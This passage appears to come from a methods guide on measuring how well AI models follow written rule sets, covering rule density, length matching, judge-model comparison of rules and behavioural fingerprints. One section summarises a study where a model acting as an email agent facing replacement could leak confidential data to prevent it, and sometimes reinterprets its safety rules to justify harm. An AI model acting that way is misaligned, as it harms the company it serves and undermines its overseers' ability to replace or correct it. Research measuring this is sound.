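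Adherence has the same limitation. It counts only *applicable* checks, so it excludes cases where the assistant follows a rule that doesn't apply, such as by offering a refund for an order that is only nine days late. A rule set with more rules creates more opportunities for this error. The shop should therefore also count how often the assistant applies a rule outside its conditions, and report that figure next to adherence.

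The direction of the effect seems to carry over from word replacement to behavioural rules, since adherence per instruction falls with density in every kind of task described here. Little else in the word-replacement results carries over. Losing one's place is mainly a risk when copying a long text. A replacement rule has one correct outcome and a condition that the model can easily check, whereas "apologise if the item arrived damaged" requires the model to recognise damage from a customer's description. Most behavioural rules also don't apply in most conversations, and training has already made some of them habitual, such as being polite. Even if GPT-4o mini can hold 37 replacement rules, it doesn't follow that 30 behavioural obligations are safe.

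Evidence from realistic rule sets shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications and finds that performance generally declines as instructions get longer and as they contain more constraints. Since long instructions tend to contain more constraints, the two trends may reflect a single effect. Longer instructions may also come from harder applications.

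### The position of a rule in the list

Adding rules can change the position of existing ones in the list, which can affect how well a model follows them. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models favour earlier instructions. According to Kutomanov's review of that work, the bias was close to zero for short lists, peaked at 150 to 200 instructions, and faded at the highest densities, where the models missed words from all parts of the list. The review also describes an experiment with lists of 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-4 favoured early words and LLaMA3-8b favoured late ones. In Vasileva's test, with at most 12 constraints in random order, position made almost no difference.

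For lists as short as the shop's, the effect is therefore likely to be small, and its direction will depend on the model. The shop can remove most of it by shuffling the rules for each run, which treats their order as one more variation in wording. Shuffling is safe only if no rule refers to "the rule above" and their order doesn't indicate priority.

The position of the whole list can matter more. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised per-rule adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. The move lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and did not clearly change it for Claude Sonnet 5. Differences of this size could obscure the shop's five-point gap, so both sets need to go in the same place.

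### Length without more rules

To test whether length alone matters, researchers have to add words without adding tasks. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, did this with data instead of rules. They gave 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 2,000 short items at a time, such as film reviews, and asked how many were positive. They used only items that every model classified correctly when given them one at a time. All the models did worse as the number of items grew, and all succeeded less than 20% of the time with 2,000 items.

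In a further test on the cheaper models, Chen and colleagues padded each item with sentences such as "The grass is green", which raised the average item length from about 136 tokens (words or parts of words) to 326. With the number of items held constant, success rates hardly changed. Natural differences in length were also nearly unrelated to success, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.12 at every fixed number of items.

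The items were data to process rather than rules to follow, and the models may have found it easy to skip padding that was labelled as irrelevant. Scoring was also all-or-nothing, so some of the decline with more items comes from there being more chances for an error. Still, the experiment is good evidence that extra words need not hurt performance when they don't add to the task.

Anand and Chattaraj got a less reassuring result when they padded lists of instructions. They compared four versions of the same lists of 20 instructions: the original, a rewritten version, one padded with extra tokens, and one sorted by instruction type. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed.

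| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| Rewritten | 56.0 | 50.3 | 32.2 |
| Padded | 48.6 | 48.2 | 21.2 |
| Sorted by type | 50.1 | 46.3 | 21.4 |

Padding barely affected GPT-5-mini and slightly helped Gemini, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about 14 points. Sorting the same instructions lowered Claude's score by almost 13 points, so position can matter a lot in some short lists, at least when many of the instructions conflict.

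### What length matching isolates in *Model Spec Midtraining*

Researchers comparing two kinds of content often make the texts equally long so that length can't explain the result. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses three specifications that share the same five core rules. The first states only the rules, the second adds the reasons for each rule, and the third expands each rule into many subrules until it is as long as the second.

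Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on the specifications instead of putting them in a prompt. Each model learned from synthetic documents that discussed one specification, then from example conversations that complied with it, with the same amount of training data for each specification. They tested the models as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. Both longer specifications led to less misaligned behaviour than the bare rules. They also looked for "policy misuse" in the models' reasoning, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

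| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Li and colleagues compared the bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one adding subrules and the other adding reasons. Both reduced policy misuse, but the version with reasons reduced it by more, so greater length can't fully explain its benefit. Matching the length of the two additions isolates the effect of their content.

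The experiment does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of the number of rules. The version with subrules contains many more obligations than the bare rules, while the version with reasons adds none. The version with reasons matches the version with subrules only in length, so no two of the three versions match in both length and obligations. The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement over the bare rules came from length alone. Measuring that would require another specification padded with neutral text. Because the training data was equal in size, each subrule presumably got a smaller share of it than each core rule did in the bare version.

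The result may not apply to prompts, where giving a reason made no significant difference to how well coding agents followed a direct instruction. It still matters for comparisons of authorship, because the same researchers designed all three specifications and the rate of policy misuse in one model varied tenfold across them. If drafting with a model tends to produce rules with reasons attached, a similar difference that has nothing to do with who took part could appear between two authorship processes.

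### Correcting for length and density

Making two rule sets equal in one respect can leave them unequal in others. The two constitutions in *Collective Constitutional AI* each contained 95 ideas, but one had 75 principles and the other had 58. Every correction method has some version of this problem, so the choice depends on which distortion the evaluator can best tolerate.

Trimming removes obligations until the sets match. The shop could cut both sets to the 22 obligations they share, which would equalise the number of obligations and bring density closer. But the trimmed texts would no longer be the ones the two processes produced. If drafting with the model helps mainly because it covers situations the staff forgot, trimming removes that advantage. It can also damage the remaining obligations, for instance by removing one that supplied an exception to another. Cutting set A to 450 words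 without regard to content would be worse, because whoever chose the cuts would become one of its authors.

Merging overlapping rules reduces their number while, in principle, keeping every obligation. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced "rewritten" lists by grouping the instructions, merging those that overlapped, and adding a note on which to prefer when two conflicted. GPT-5-mini scored 11.8 points higher with the rewritten lists at 20 instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.7 points lower, although that loss was only marginally significant and disappeared when the researchers included shorter lists. Because the effect can differ between assistants, merging can change which rule set scores higher. Merging also changes specificity and ambiguity, and a note on priority adds new content. If a model does the merging, both sets end up partly in that model's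 phrasing, which makes the difference in authorship harder to measure.

Padding adds neutral text to the shorter set, so the shop would add 150 words to bring set B up to 600. This leaves every obligation intact, but it equalises only total length, and the 14 points that Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost show that neutral text may itself affect the score. Padding works better as a test than as a correction. If set B scores the same with and without the padding, total length probably isn't behind the gap, and the shop can go back to the original text. If the score changes, the assistant is sensitive to length, but this doesn't show that set A's additional words have the same effect, because they carry content.

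Scoring only the 22 shared obligations requires no editing, but it leaves the extra rules in the prompt. Scoring them under both the full and trimmed sets shows how much the extra rules lower adherence to the shared ones. Suppose adherence to the shared obligations is 84% under the full set A and 86% under the trimmed one, and 81% and 82% for set B. The extra rules then lower adherence by two points in set A and one point in set B, and removing them widens the gap between the sets from three points to four. Authorship cannot explain the changes, because each set is compared with a shorter version of itself.

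Statistical adjustment leaves the texts alone and estimates what the gap would be at equal density. Density varies from one conversation to the next within each set, so the shop can fit a logistic regression to the individual checks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × n + c × A

Here p is the probability that the assistant passes a check, n is the number of obligations that apply in that conversation, and A is 1 for set A and 0 for set B. The coefficient b measures the effect of density, and c measures the difference between the sets at the same density. Harada and colleagues found that a regression with the number of instructions as its only predictor could estimate prompt-level accuracy for new combinations with an error of about 10%, which is accurate enough for planning but not for resolving a five-point gap.

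The regression also assumes that density reduces adherence equally under both sets, and that busy conversations differ from quiet ones only in density. They probably differ in other ways too. A customer whose gift arrived late, damaged and at the wrong address triggers many rules at once, but is also more upset and harder to help, so b would include some of the effect of that difficulty. The regression cannot adjust for total length or the number of rules, because neither varies within a set. With only one set from each process, their effects can't be separated from the effect of authorship unless the shop edits the texts.

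## Comparing meaning with language models

The invented shop's lists of 30 and 26 obligations form 780 possible pairs. A language model can compare them all in minutes, so the shop can use one to check the 22 matches its coders found. But models also make errors, which the shop has to measure before relying on the result.

### Three methods

The cheapest method is *cosine similarity*. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. For rules a and b with vectors u and v:

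cos(a, b) = Σ uₖvₖ / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The program calculates the cosine similarity of two texts by multiplying their vectors number by number, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Identical texts score 1, and the program accepts a match if the score reaches a fixed cut-off.

The second method tests *entailment*, which means that one statement guarantees another. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two statements and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Two rules are equivalent if each entails the other, so the weaker direction sets the score:

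E(a, b) = min(P(a ⇒ b), P(b ⇒ a))

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the same approach for contract review. A tool checks whether a contract entails each key concept in a template, then tests the contract's clauses against the template to find additions. NLI models take statements as input, so the shop should rewrite the instruction "apologise" as "the assistant apologises".

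The third method is to ask a general-purpose language model whether two rules require the same conduct. The prompt contains both rules, any definitions they depend on and a list of possible answers. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists five: equal, subset, superset, intersecting and unrelated. The shop should add "conflicting", because a rule and its opposite are closely related even though no response can satisfy both.

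Under the NIST guide, experts should also state whether they are comparing the wording of two requirements, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. Two requirements that differ mainly in whether they say "users" or "individuals" only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. A study of adherence needs to compare the results of carrying out the requirements.

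The prompt should also specify which differences count. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) used a judge model to compare contract clauses extracted by AI systems with clauses marked by experts. A clause passed only if its numbers, dates, modal verbs (such as "shall"), negations and exceptions all matched. When a clause failed, the judge recorded the kind of mismatch, such as a missing or extra condition. The same checklist would suit rules for an assistant.

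### A rule with and without an exception

Suppose set A in the invented example says "never share an address" and set B says "never share an address without consent". The simplest vectors count words. The first rule has four words, the second has six, and they share four, so their cosine is 4 / (√4 × √6) = 0.82. "Keep every address private" means much the same as the rule in set A but shares only one word with it, so their cosine is 1 / (√4 × √4) = 0.25. Embedding models account for related words and would score the paraphrase much higher, but shared wording still affects their scores.

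A's rule, never to share a customer's address, entails B's rule, never to share one without the customer's consent. B's rule does not entail A's, because an assistant that shares an address after the customer agrees follows B's rule but breaks A's. If an NLI model gave the first entailment a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.10, the two-way score would be 0.10. Cosine similarity cannot show that the entailment holds in only one direction, because it gives the same number in both.

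*UGAF-ITS* (2026), which aligns three AI governance frameworks, defines one obligation as stricter than another if satisfying the first always satisfies the second, but not the reverse. By this definition, A's rule is stricter. When a customer consents and asks the assistant to pass an address to a courier, the assistant could easily score worse under set A, regardless of who wrote the rules. The shop should therefore record the pair as "A stricter" and not count it as a match.

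If the shop uses "without" to mean that the assistant *must* share an address once the customer consents, the two rules conflict. The shop should decide what such wording means before the comparison, and the prompt should limit the judge to what each rule requires or forbids.

### From pairs to whole sets

Once every pair has a score, the shop has to decide which obligations to match. In one-to-one matching, each obligation can have at most one partner. Let s(i, j) be the score for obligation i in set A and obligation j in set B, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the program matches them and 0 if not. The program excludes pairs below the cut-off and chooses the matches that maximise

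Σ s(i, j) × x(i, j)

Matching the highest-scoring pair first can give a worse result. Suppose A1 scores 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 scores 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2, and the cut-off is 0.7. Matching A1 with B1 leaves A2 without a partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, would instead match A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total score of 1.6.

These scores are also inconsistent. If A1 is equivalent to both B1 and B2, and A2 is equivalent to B1, then A2 must also be equivalent to B2. At least one of the four scores is wrong, so a person should look at all four rules before the shop counts two matches.

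One-to-one matching also fails when one rule equals several. Suppose set A says "If an item arrives damaged, apologise and offer a refund", and set B puts the apology and the refund in separate rules. A's rule entails each of B's, but neither of B's entails A's, so the program finds no match although the sets require the same conduct. The remedy is to test the rules in B as a group. Rule a is equivalent to the group b₁, ..., bₖ if:

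- a ⇒ bᵢ for every i, and
- (b₁ and ... and bₖ) ⇒ a

Splitting both sets into obligations first removes most of these cases. For the rest, the shop needs a way to find likely groups, because even 26 obligations form 2,600 groups of three. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Better Call CLAUSE* when they compared the errors that models reported in contracts with the errors they had planted. They linked a reported error to a planted one if the two passages shared a sentence, and treated each connected cluster as one match. The shop could link two obligations if either entails the other, then apply the group test to each cluster.

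A broad rule such as "treat customers fairly" may link obligations that have little else in common, so large clusters need a human check. Merging too many obligations can also hide differences between rule sets. *UGAF-ITS* condenses 154 obligations into 12 controls, and two rule sets compared only by those controls could match completely while differing in most of their thresholds.

Another option is to give the judge all of set B and ask, for each obligation in set A, whether following B would guarantee it. This accounts for exceptions elsewhere in B. But a stricter rule also guarantees a looser one, so obligations covered in only one direction should be reported separately from those covered in both.

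### Reversals and lost qualifiers

Embedding models often score a rule and its opposite as highly similar. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. Across a larger collection, the negation scored as more similar in about 23% of cases even when people had rated the alternative sentence as nearly equivalent to the original.

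This is mostly an effect of wording, because people can reverse a rule by changing one word, whereas a paraphrase usually changes most of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same. The system accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the cut-off of 0.60. The system was worst at detecting a weakened duty ("must" to "should") or a changed quantity, both of which are likely differences between two rule sets.

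Frias also tested nine embedding set-ups on pairs in which wording and meaning varied independently. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen equivalent pair scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When reversals and paraphrases had the same number of words in common with the original, the two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90, so embeddings carry some information about negation. But no single cut-off worked well for all pairs, because the best one depended heavily on how much wording a pair shared.

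Entailment is more sensitive to small changes. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes that changed their legal force, for example by replacing "must" with "may". For a sentence s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, Baral calculated how far the edit moved a method's score m from "identical" towards "unrelated":

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

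The margin was only 0.02 to 0.04 for seven embedding-based methods, compared with 0.67 for two-way entailment and 0.37 for a judge model.

However, Baral did not test harmless paraphrases, so the entailment model may also give lower scores when only the wording changes. The edits also resemble the examples in NLI training data. In Frias's tests, an NLI model was good at separating faithful rewrites from altered ones on one collection (AUROC 0.83) but barely better than chance on a collection written separately (0.53). Entailment is the right definition of a match, but an off-the-shelf NLI model may test for it poorly.

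The results also depend on the kind of alteration. Averaged over the 13 scoring methods that Baral compared, dropping a negation produced a margin of 0.33, while swapping "insurer" and "insured" produced only 0.04. Scope is another weak point for AI systems that handle legal text. Yadav and Gurugubelli's judge classed 62% to 71% of the mismatches between extracted clauses and the experts' versions as scope errors, where the clause covered the wrong range of cases.

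### How models compare with experts

In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) built a system that compares sections of a police department's policies, which closely resemble rule sets for an assistant. They tested it on 302 pairs of sections. When shown a pair directly, the system identified 84% of redundant pairs and 89% of conflicting ones, but it also wrongly reported a relationship in 21% of unrelated pairs.

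Of the 57 redundant pairs, 33 were word-for-word identical, which makes the system's figure for redundant pairs less impressive. If it recognised all of those, it found only 15 of the other 24. Baker and colleagues also call a section redundant if another section contains its content, and the stricter address rule arguably contains the content of the looser one. Language models proposed the labels and people checked only disputed cases, so the test doesn't show how the system compares with experts.

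The system was worse at finding pairs than at judging them. When it had to search whole documents, it found only 56% of redundant pairs and 62% of conflicts. The shop can avoid most of these misses by checking all 780 pairs. A simpler version of the police system judged about 4,800 pairs for $13, so checking the shop's pairs once would cost around $2.

Comparisons of language models with experts give mixed results. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), five models and three AI safety researchers rated how similar the documents in each of two pairs of policy documents were on 15 topics, from 0 to 5. The models differed from the researchers by one to two points on average, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of researcher. The prompts contained no detailed scoring guide or examples, which may explain some of the gap.

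Baral found closer agreement between a judge model and five law students who rated how well 297 simplified insurance clauses preserved the original meaning. The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the students' average, while a single student's ratings correlated at only 0.60 with the average of the other four.

Measuring only the change in clause length gave a correlation of 0.64, higher than any embedding or entailment method. The students deducted points for each error, and the most common error was leaving something out. The same judge model gave an average score of 6.7 out of 10 to the statutory sentences whose legal force Baral had changed. Agreement with experts on ordinary examples therefore doesn't show that a judge model will detect a small but decisive change.

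A high detection rate can also mislead. Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked models whether contracts contained a discrepancy. In one group, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a discrepancy in 96% of the contracts from which the researchers had removed important information. Its overall accuracy was only 50%, which implies it also reported one in about 95% of unaltered contracts. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the shop should measure its own judge's errors instead of relying on these rates.

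### The judge's prompt

A judge model's verdict can change when someone rewords the question. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models the original prompt and four rewordings for each of several evaluation tasks. When the prompt stayed the same, repeated runs agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average kappa fell to 0.40 or 0.24, since the paper gives different figures in different places. People given the same rewordings reached 0.80.

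Some of the rewordings may have changed the task. One prompt uses "understandable" where another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. But people given the same prompts were much more consistent, so this can explain only part of the drop. Embedding similarity did not help identify safe rewordings, since more similar prompts did not produce more consistent verdicts.

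The task closest to comparing rules was judging how far two texts contained the same information, and its average kappa was 0.39. Judging whether evidence supported an answer, which is closer to one-way entailment, was more stable at 0.69. This is a reason to ask the judge separately whether rule A guarantees rule B and whether B guarantees A, instead of for one overall rating. The two tasks used different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

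Numerical ratings can also understate large differences in meaning. Baral's original prompt told the judge to deduct one point per legal error, so even a complete reversal lost only one point. A shorter prompt without the list of error types raised the margin from 0.42 to 0.69, while repeating a prompt changed it by only 0.002. Asking the judge for a category instead of a number avoids this problem.

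Using several wordings of the prompt also helps. On the task about shared information, scores from a single standard prompt correlated at 0.42 with human ratings, and scores averaged over five wordings correlated at 0.54. Keeping only the cases where more than half of the wordings gave the same score raised the correlation to 0.63, no doubt partly because this removed difficult cases. The shop can use several wordings too and send pairs without a majority score to a person.

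### Why the drafting model should not judge

The model that helped write set A should not decide whether set B is equivalent. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied language models that judge responses against individual criteria. Even when a program could verify the right answer, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failing response if they had written it. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

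Comparing two rules differs from grading a response, and none of these studies measured self-preference in judgements of equivalence, but self-preference could still distort those judgements. The drafting model might read its own rule generously, supplying an exception that the text leaves out, while reading the staff's rule literally. It would then find too often that A guarantees B and too rarely that B guarantees A, making set A look more complete than it is. If the drafting conversation is still in its context, the model will also have information about the rules' intended meaning that the assistant won't have when following them.

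Models also tend to favour text from their own family, so the judge should come from a different developer. The prompt shouldn't say who wrote either set, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels alone can bias a judge in either direction. The judge may still recognise a familiar style without a label, so the shop should present each pair in both orders and measure the judge's errors separately for rules from each set.

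### Calibrating with planted changes

To measure those errors, the shop needs pairs whose right answer it already knows. It can take obligations from both sets and write paraphrases that keep each requirement and alterations that change it. Useful alterations include deleting an exception, changing "ten days" to "fourteen", replacing "must" with "may" and adding a negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) suggests others, such as swapping who does what to whom or changing which word a qualifier applies to.

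Each kind should include variants both close to and far from the original wording. Otherwise, as in Frias's tests, the judge's score may reflect only how much the wording changed. Neither the judge nor the drafting model should write the variants, and two people should confirm that each paraphrase preserves the requirement.

The shop then calculates two error rates: the share of alterations that the judge accepts as equivalent, and the share of paraphrases that it rejects. In the invented example, the shop tests 100 of each with five wordings of the prompt and varies how many "equal" verdicts it requires for a match.

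| "Equal" verdicts required | Alterations accepted | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% | 4% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 24% |

Accepting an alteration is the more serious error, because it leaves a difference in content that the shop might later credit to authorship. If the judge rejects a paraphrase, the shop only loses a usable obligation or a few minutes of a coder's time. But requiring all five verdicts to be matches would reject nearly a quarter of true matches, so the shop requires four. It should also check the error rate for each type of alteration, because a judge with an average error rate of 8% could still miss half of all deleted exceptions.

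For cosine or entailment scores, the shop can try different cut-offs in the same way. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) plots the scores for harmless changes and for negations as two curves. Where the curves overlap heavily, no cut-off will separate harmless changes from negations. A cut-off that sounds strict can also reject sentences that match, since Baral's entailment model gave an average probability of only 0.78 to a sentence paired with itself.

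The shop should choose the cut-off using one group of planted pairs and measure the final error rates on a second group written by someone else. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. The rule was 75% accurate on the collection used to set it but 53% accurate on a collection written separately, where guessing would give 50%.

The error rates also allow a correction to the number of matches. Suppose n pairs are close enough to be plausible matches, the judge accepts M of them, f is the share of alterations it accepts and r is the share of paraphrases it rejects. The estimated number of true matches is:

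N = (M − f × n) / (1 − f − r)

If 30 of the shop's 780 pairs are plausible and the judge accepts 21, the estimate is (21 − 0.08 × 30) / (1 − 0.08 − 0.10) = 22.7, close to the coders' 22. With only 100 planted alterations, the true f could be from about 4% to 15%, but the estimate stays between 22.0 and 23.0 across that range. The correction assumes that real differences between the sets are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. It also doesn't identify which matches are wrong, so the coders should reread every pair on which they and the judge disagree.

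## Comparing the behaviour that two rule sets produce on fixed prompts

Coders and judge models can agree that two rules match even when readers would apply them differently. In the invented shop, the coders matched the two rules on refunds for damaged items. But set A's examples are a cracked screen and a torn seam, and a reader who takes them as a guide to how bad the damage must be would refuse a refund for a scratch. The shop can find such differences by applying both rule sets to the same cases and comparing the results. A rule set's *behavioural fingerprint* is the pattern of verdicts or responses it produces on a fixed set of prompts.

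### Building a fingerprint from verdicts

1. Write a set of cases, each with a customer's message and a reply. Some replies should follow the rules and others should break them.
2. Freeze the cases before collecting any verdicts, so that nobody can drop those on which the sets differ. Rhodes and Singer do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits it.
3. Give both rule sets to the same reader models, which are models that had no part in writing either set.
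4. Ask each reader whether each reply complies, and store the full prompt and answer along with the verdict.
5. Compare the verdicts under set A with those under set B, case by case.

The same readers have to judge both sets because some readers are stricter than others. In *SpecEval*, two judges could differ by more than 0.09 when scoring the same model against the same specification. If one panel judged set A and another judged set B, a gap of that size between the panels could look like a difference in content.

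Verdicts also depend on how much of the rule set a reader sees at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess 500 fixed conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge assessed the conversations with one rule at a time and with the whole list. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and the judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole list. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against regulated advice, it found that a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule, but it found no violation when it saw all 57 rules.

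A judge's verdict on the whole list contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had 57. Set A has 30 obligations and set B has 26, so readers who saw the whole sets might judge A slightly more leniently just because it is longer.

The shop should therefore ask about one obligation at a time, and count a reply as breaking the set if it breaks any obligation. Each question should include the definitions, exceptions and priority clauses that affect the obligation. Some of the leniency may be legitimate, since lawyers also interpret a provision in light of the rest of the statute. The shop could also collect whole-set verdicts and have a person review the cases where the two methods give different results.

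### Measuring agreement

The table shows eight invented cases, with the majority verdict of the shop's readers.

| Case | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Item arrives with a cracked screen; reply apologises and offers a refund | Complies | Complies |
| Item arrives with a cracked screen; reply offers nothing | Breaks | Breaks |
| Stranger asks for a customer's address; reply refuses | Complies | Complies |
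| Stranger asks for a customer's address; reply gives it | Breaks | Breaks |
| Customer consents to sharing an address with a courier; reply shares it | Breaks | Complies |
| Customer consents to sharing an address with a courier; reply does not share it | Complies | Complies |
| Item arrives with a scratch; reply apologises but offers no refund | Complies | Breaks |
| Customer tries to use an expired gift card; reply accepts it | Breaks | Complies |

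The sets agree on five of the eight cases, or 62.5%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Readers found that four replies comply with set A and five comply with set B, so chance agreement is (4/8 × 5/8) + (4/8 × 3/8) = 50%. Cohen's kappa is then (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The shop should also report which set forbids the reply in each disagreement, because a stricter set can lower adherence regardless of who wrote it. Here, set A forbids two replies that set B allows, and B forbids one that A allows.

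The two courier cases show that the replies matter as much as the messages. Both cases begin with the same request, but only the reply that shares the address reveals the difference between the rule sets, because a cautious reply will often comply with both the strict rule and the loose one.

Even identical rule sets would not produce 100% agreement, because models do not always repeat their verdicts. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two responses a principle favoured. When one model judged twice, it gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, and two different models agreed 72.2% of the time. The shop should therefore have its readers judge set A twice. If the two runs agree on 94% of cases, and sets A and B agree on 91%, the difference in text accounts for only about three points of disagreement.

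### Choosing the prompts

Easy cases make different rule sets look alike. In the table, the two sets agree on all four easy cases, which are about cracked screens and strangers, but on only one of the four harder ones. At those rates, a fingerprint with 90 easy cases and 10 harder ones would show 92.5% agreement between the same two sets.

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of questions affects the detection of a copied system prompt. They put the same questions to models under an original prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt from the same field. For each question, they converted three answers per prompt into vectors and averaged them. They then calculated how much closer the original's average was to the paraphrase's than to the unrelated prompt's. Without the unrelated prompt for comparison, almost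 any two prompts would look similar, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other.

On questions where the unrelated prompt and the original produced very similar answers (cosine similarity above 0.85), the paraphrase's answers were only 0.011 closer to the original's. On questions where that similarity was below 0.7, they were 0.199 closer. Many questions in the high-similarity group have a standard answer that a model gives under any prompt. On a general-knowledge test, choosing the questions most sensitive to the prompt raised the AUROC for recognising the paraphrase from 0.878 to 0.980.

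The shop can select sensitive cases too, but it must not select them by whether A and B disagree. Keeping only the disagreements would exaggerate the difference, and dropping them would hide it. Before testing the suspected copy, Chen and colleagues ranked their questions by how well each separated the original prompt from the unrelated one. The shop could similarly rank cases by how well they separate each of its sets from another company's rules.

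Cases in which principles conflict can reveal effects that general questions miss. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different medical-ethics constitutions in their system prompts. On 400 general questions about ethics, Llama-3-8B scored 1.70 out of 2 without a constitution and 1.72 with one based on guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). On 400 clinical dilemmas, the same constitution lowered its score from 1.57 to 1.25. The shop could therefore include some trade-off scenarios, but should report their results separately.

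The cases also need to cover every obligation in either set. If the shop wrote them only from set A, it would miss anything that only set B requires. Rhodes and Singer write four prompts for each rule, including a boundary case. If the shop wrote four for each of the 34 different obligations in its two sets, it would have 136 messages, or 272 cases if each message has one reply that follows the obligation and one that breaks it.

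Smaller sets of prompts are enough for some purposes. Yang and colleagues found that using 30 dilemmas to choose a constitution for a model gave the same result as using all 400 about 90% of the time. But choosing the best of four constitutions is easier than confirming that two rule sets match. If two rule sets agreed on all 30 randomly chosen cases, their true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 10%, and if they agreed on 272 such cases, it could still be about 1%.

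Comparing behaviour on boundary cases shows whether the two rule sets differ, but not how often the difference matters. Measuring that requires a second comparison, on a random sample of real conversations. If the two sets produce different behaviour on many boundary cases but few real conversations, they differ mainly in situations that rarely arise.

### Testing responses instead of verdicts

A fingerprint can also consist of the replies that a model writes under each rule set. Since the model may answer the same message differently each time, the shop has to compare two distributions of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for a similar problem, which was to check whether a company selling access to a language model was really serving the original version. The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

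MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies to the same prompt from one source, y and y′ are replies from the other, and k measures how alike two replies are. E is the average over many pairs, and the test then averages over prompts. MMD is positive if replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. Gao and colleagues got good results with a simple k that counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a program shuffles the replies between the two sources many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original ones.

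With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of replies than the weights Meta had released.

Comparing replies character by character is too sensitive a test of whether two rule sets match in content. The test could detect that a Llama model had received extra training on code even when the model was only continuing Wikipedia passages, and it would probably also flag two rule sets that have the same requirements but differ in tone. Tone can also distort fingerprints based on vectors. On a short-answer task, Chen and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking for a formal academic tone lowered the AUROC for recognising a copied prompt from 0.978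 to 0.547.

The shop can avoid this by sorting replies into choices before it compares them. *AgentProv* (2026), which checks AI providers by the tools their models choose to use, sets k to 1 if two responses to the same prompt make the same choice and to 0 if they do not. For a single prompt, MMD then becomes

MMD = Σ (pₐ − qₐ)²

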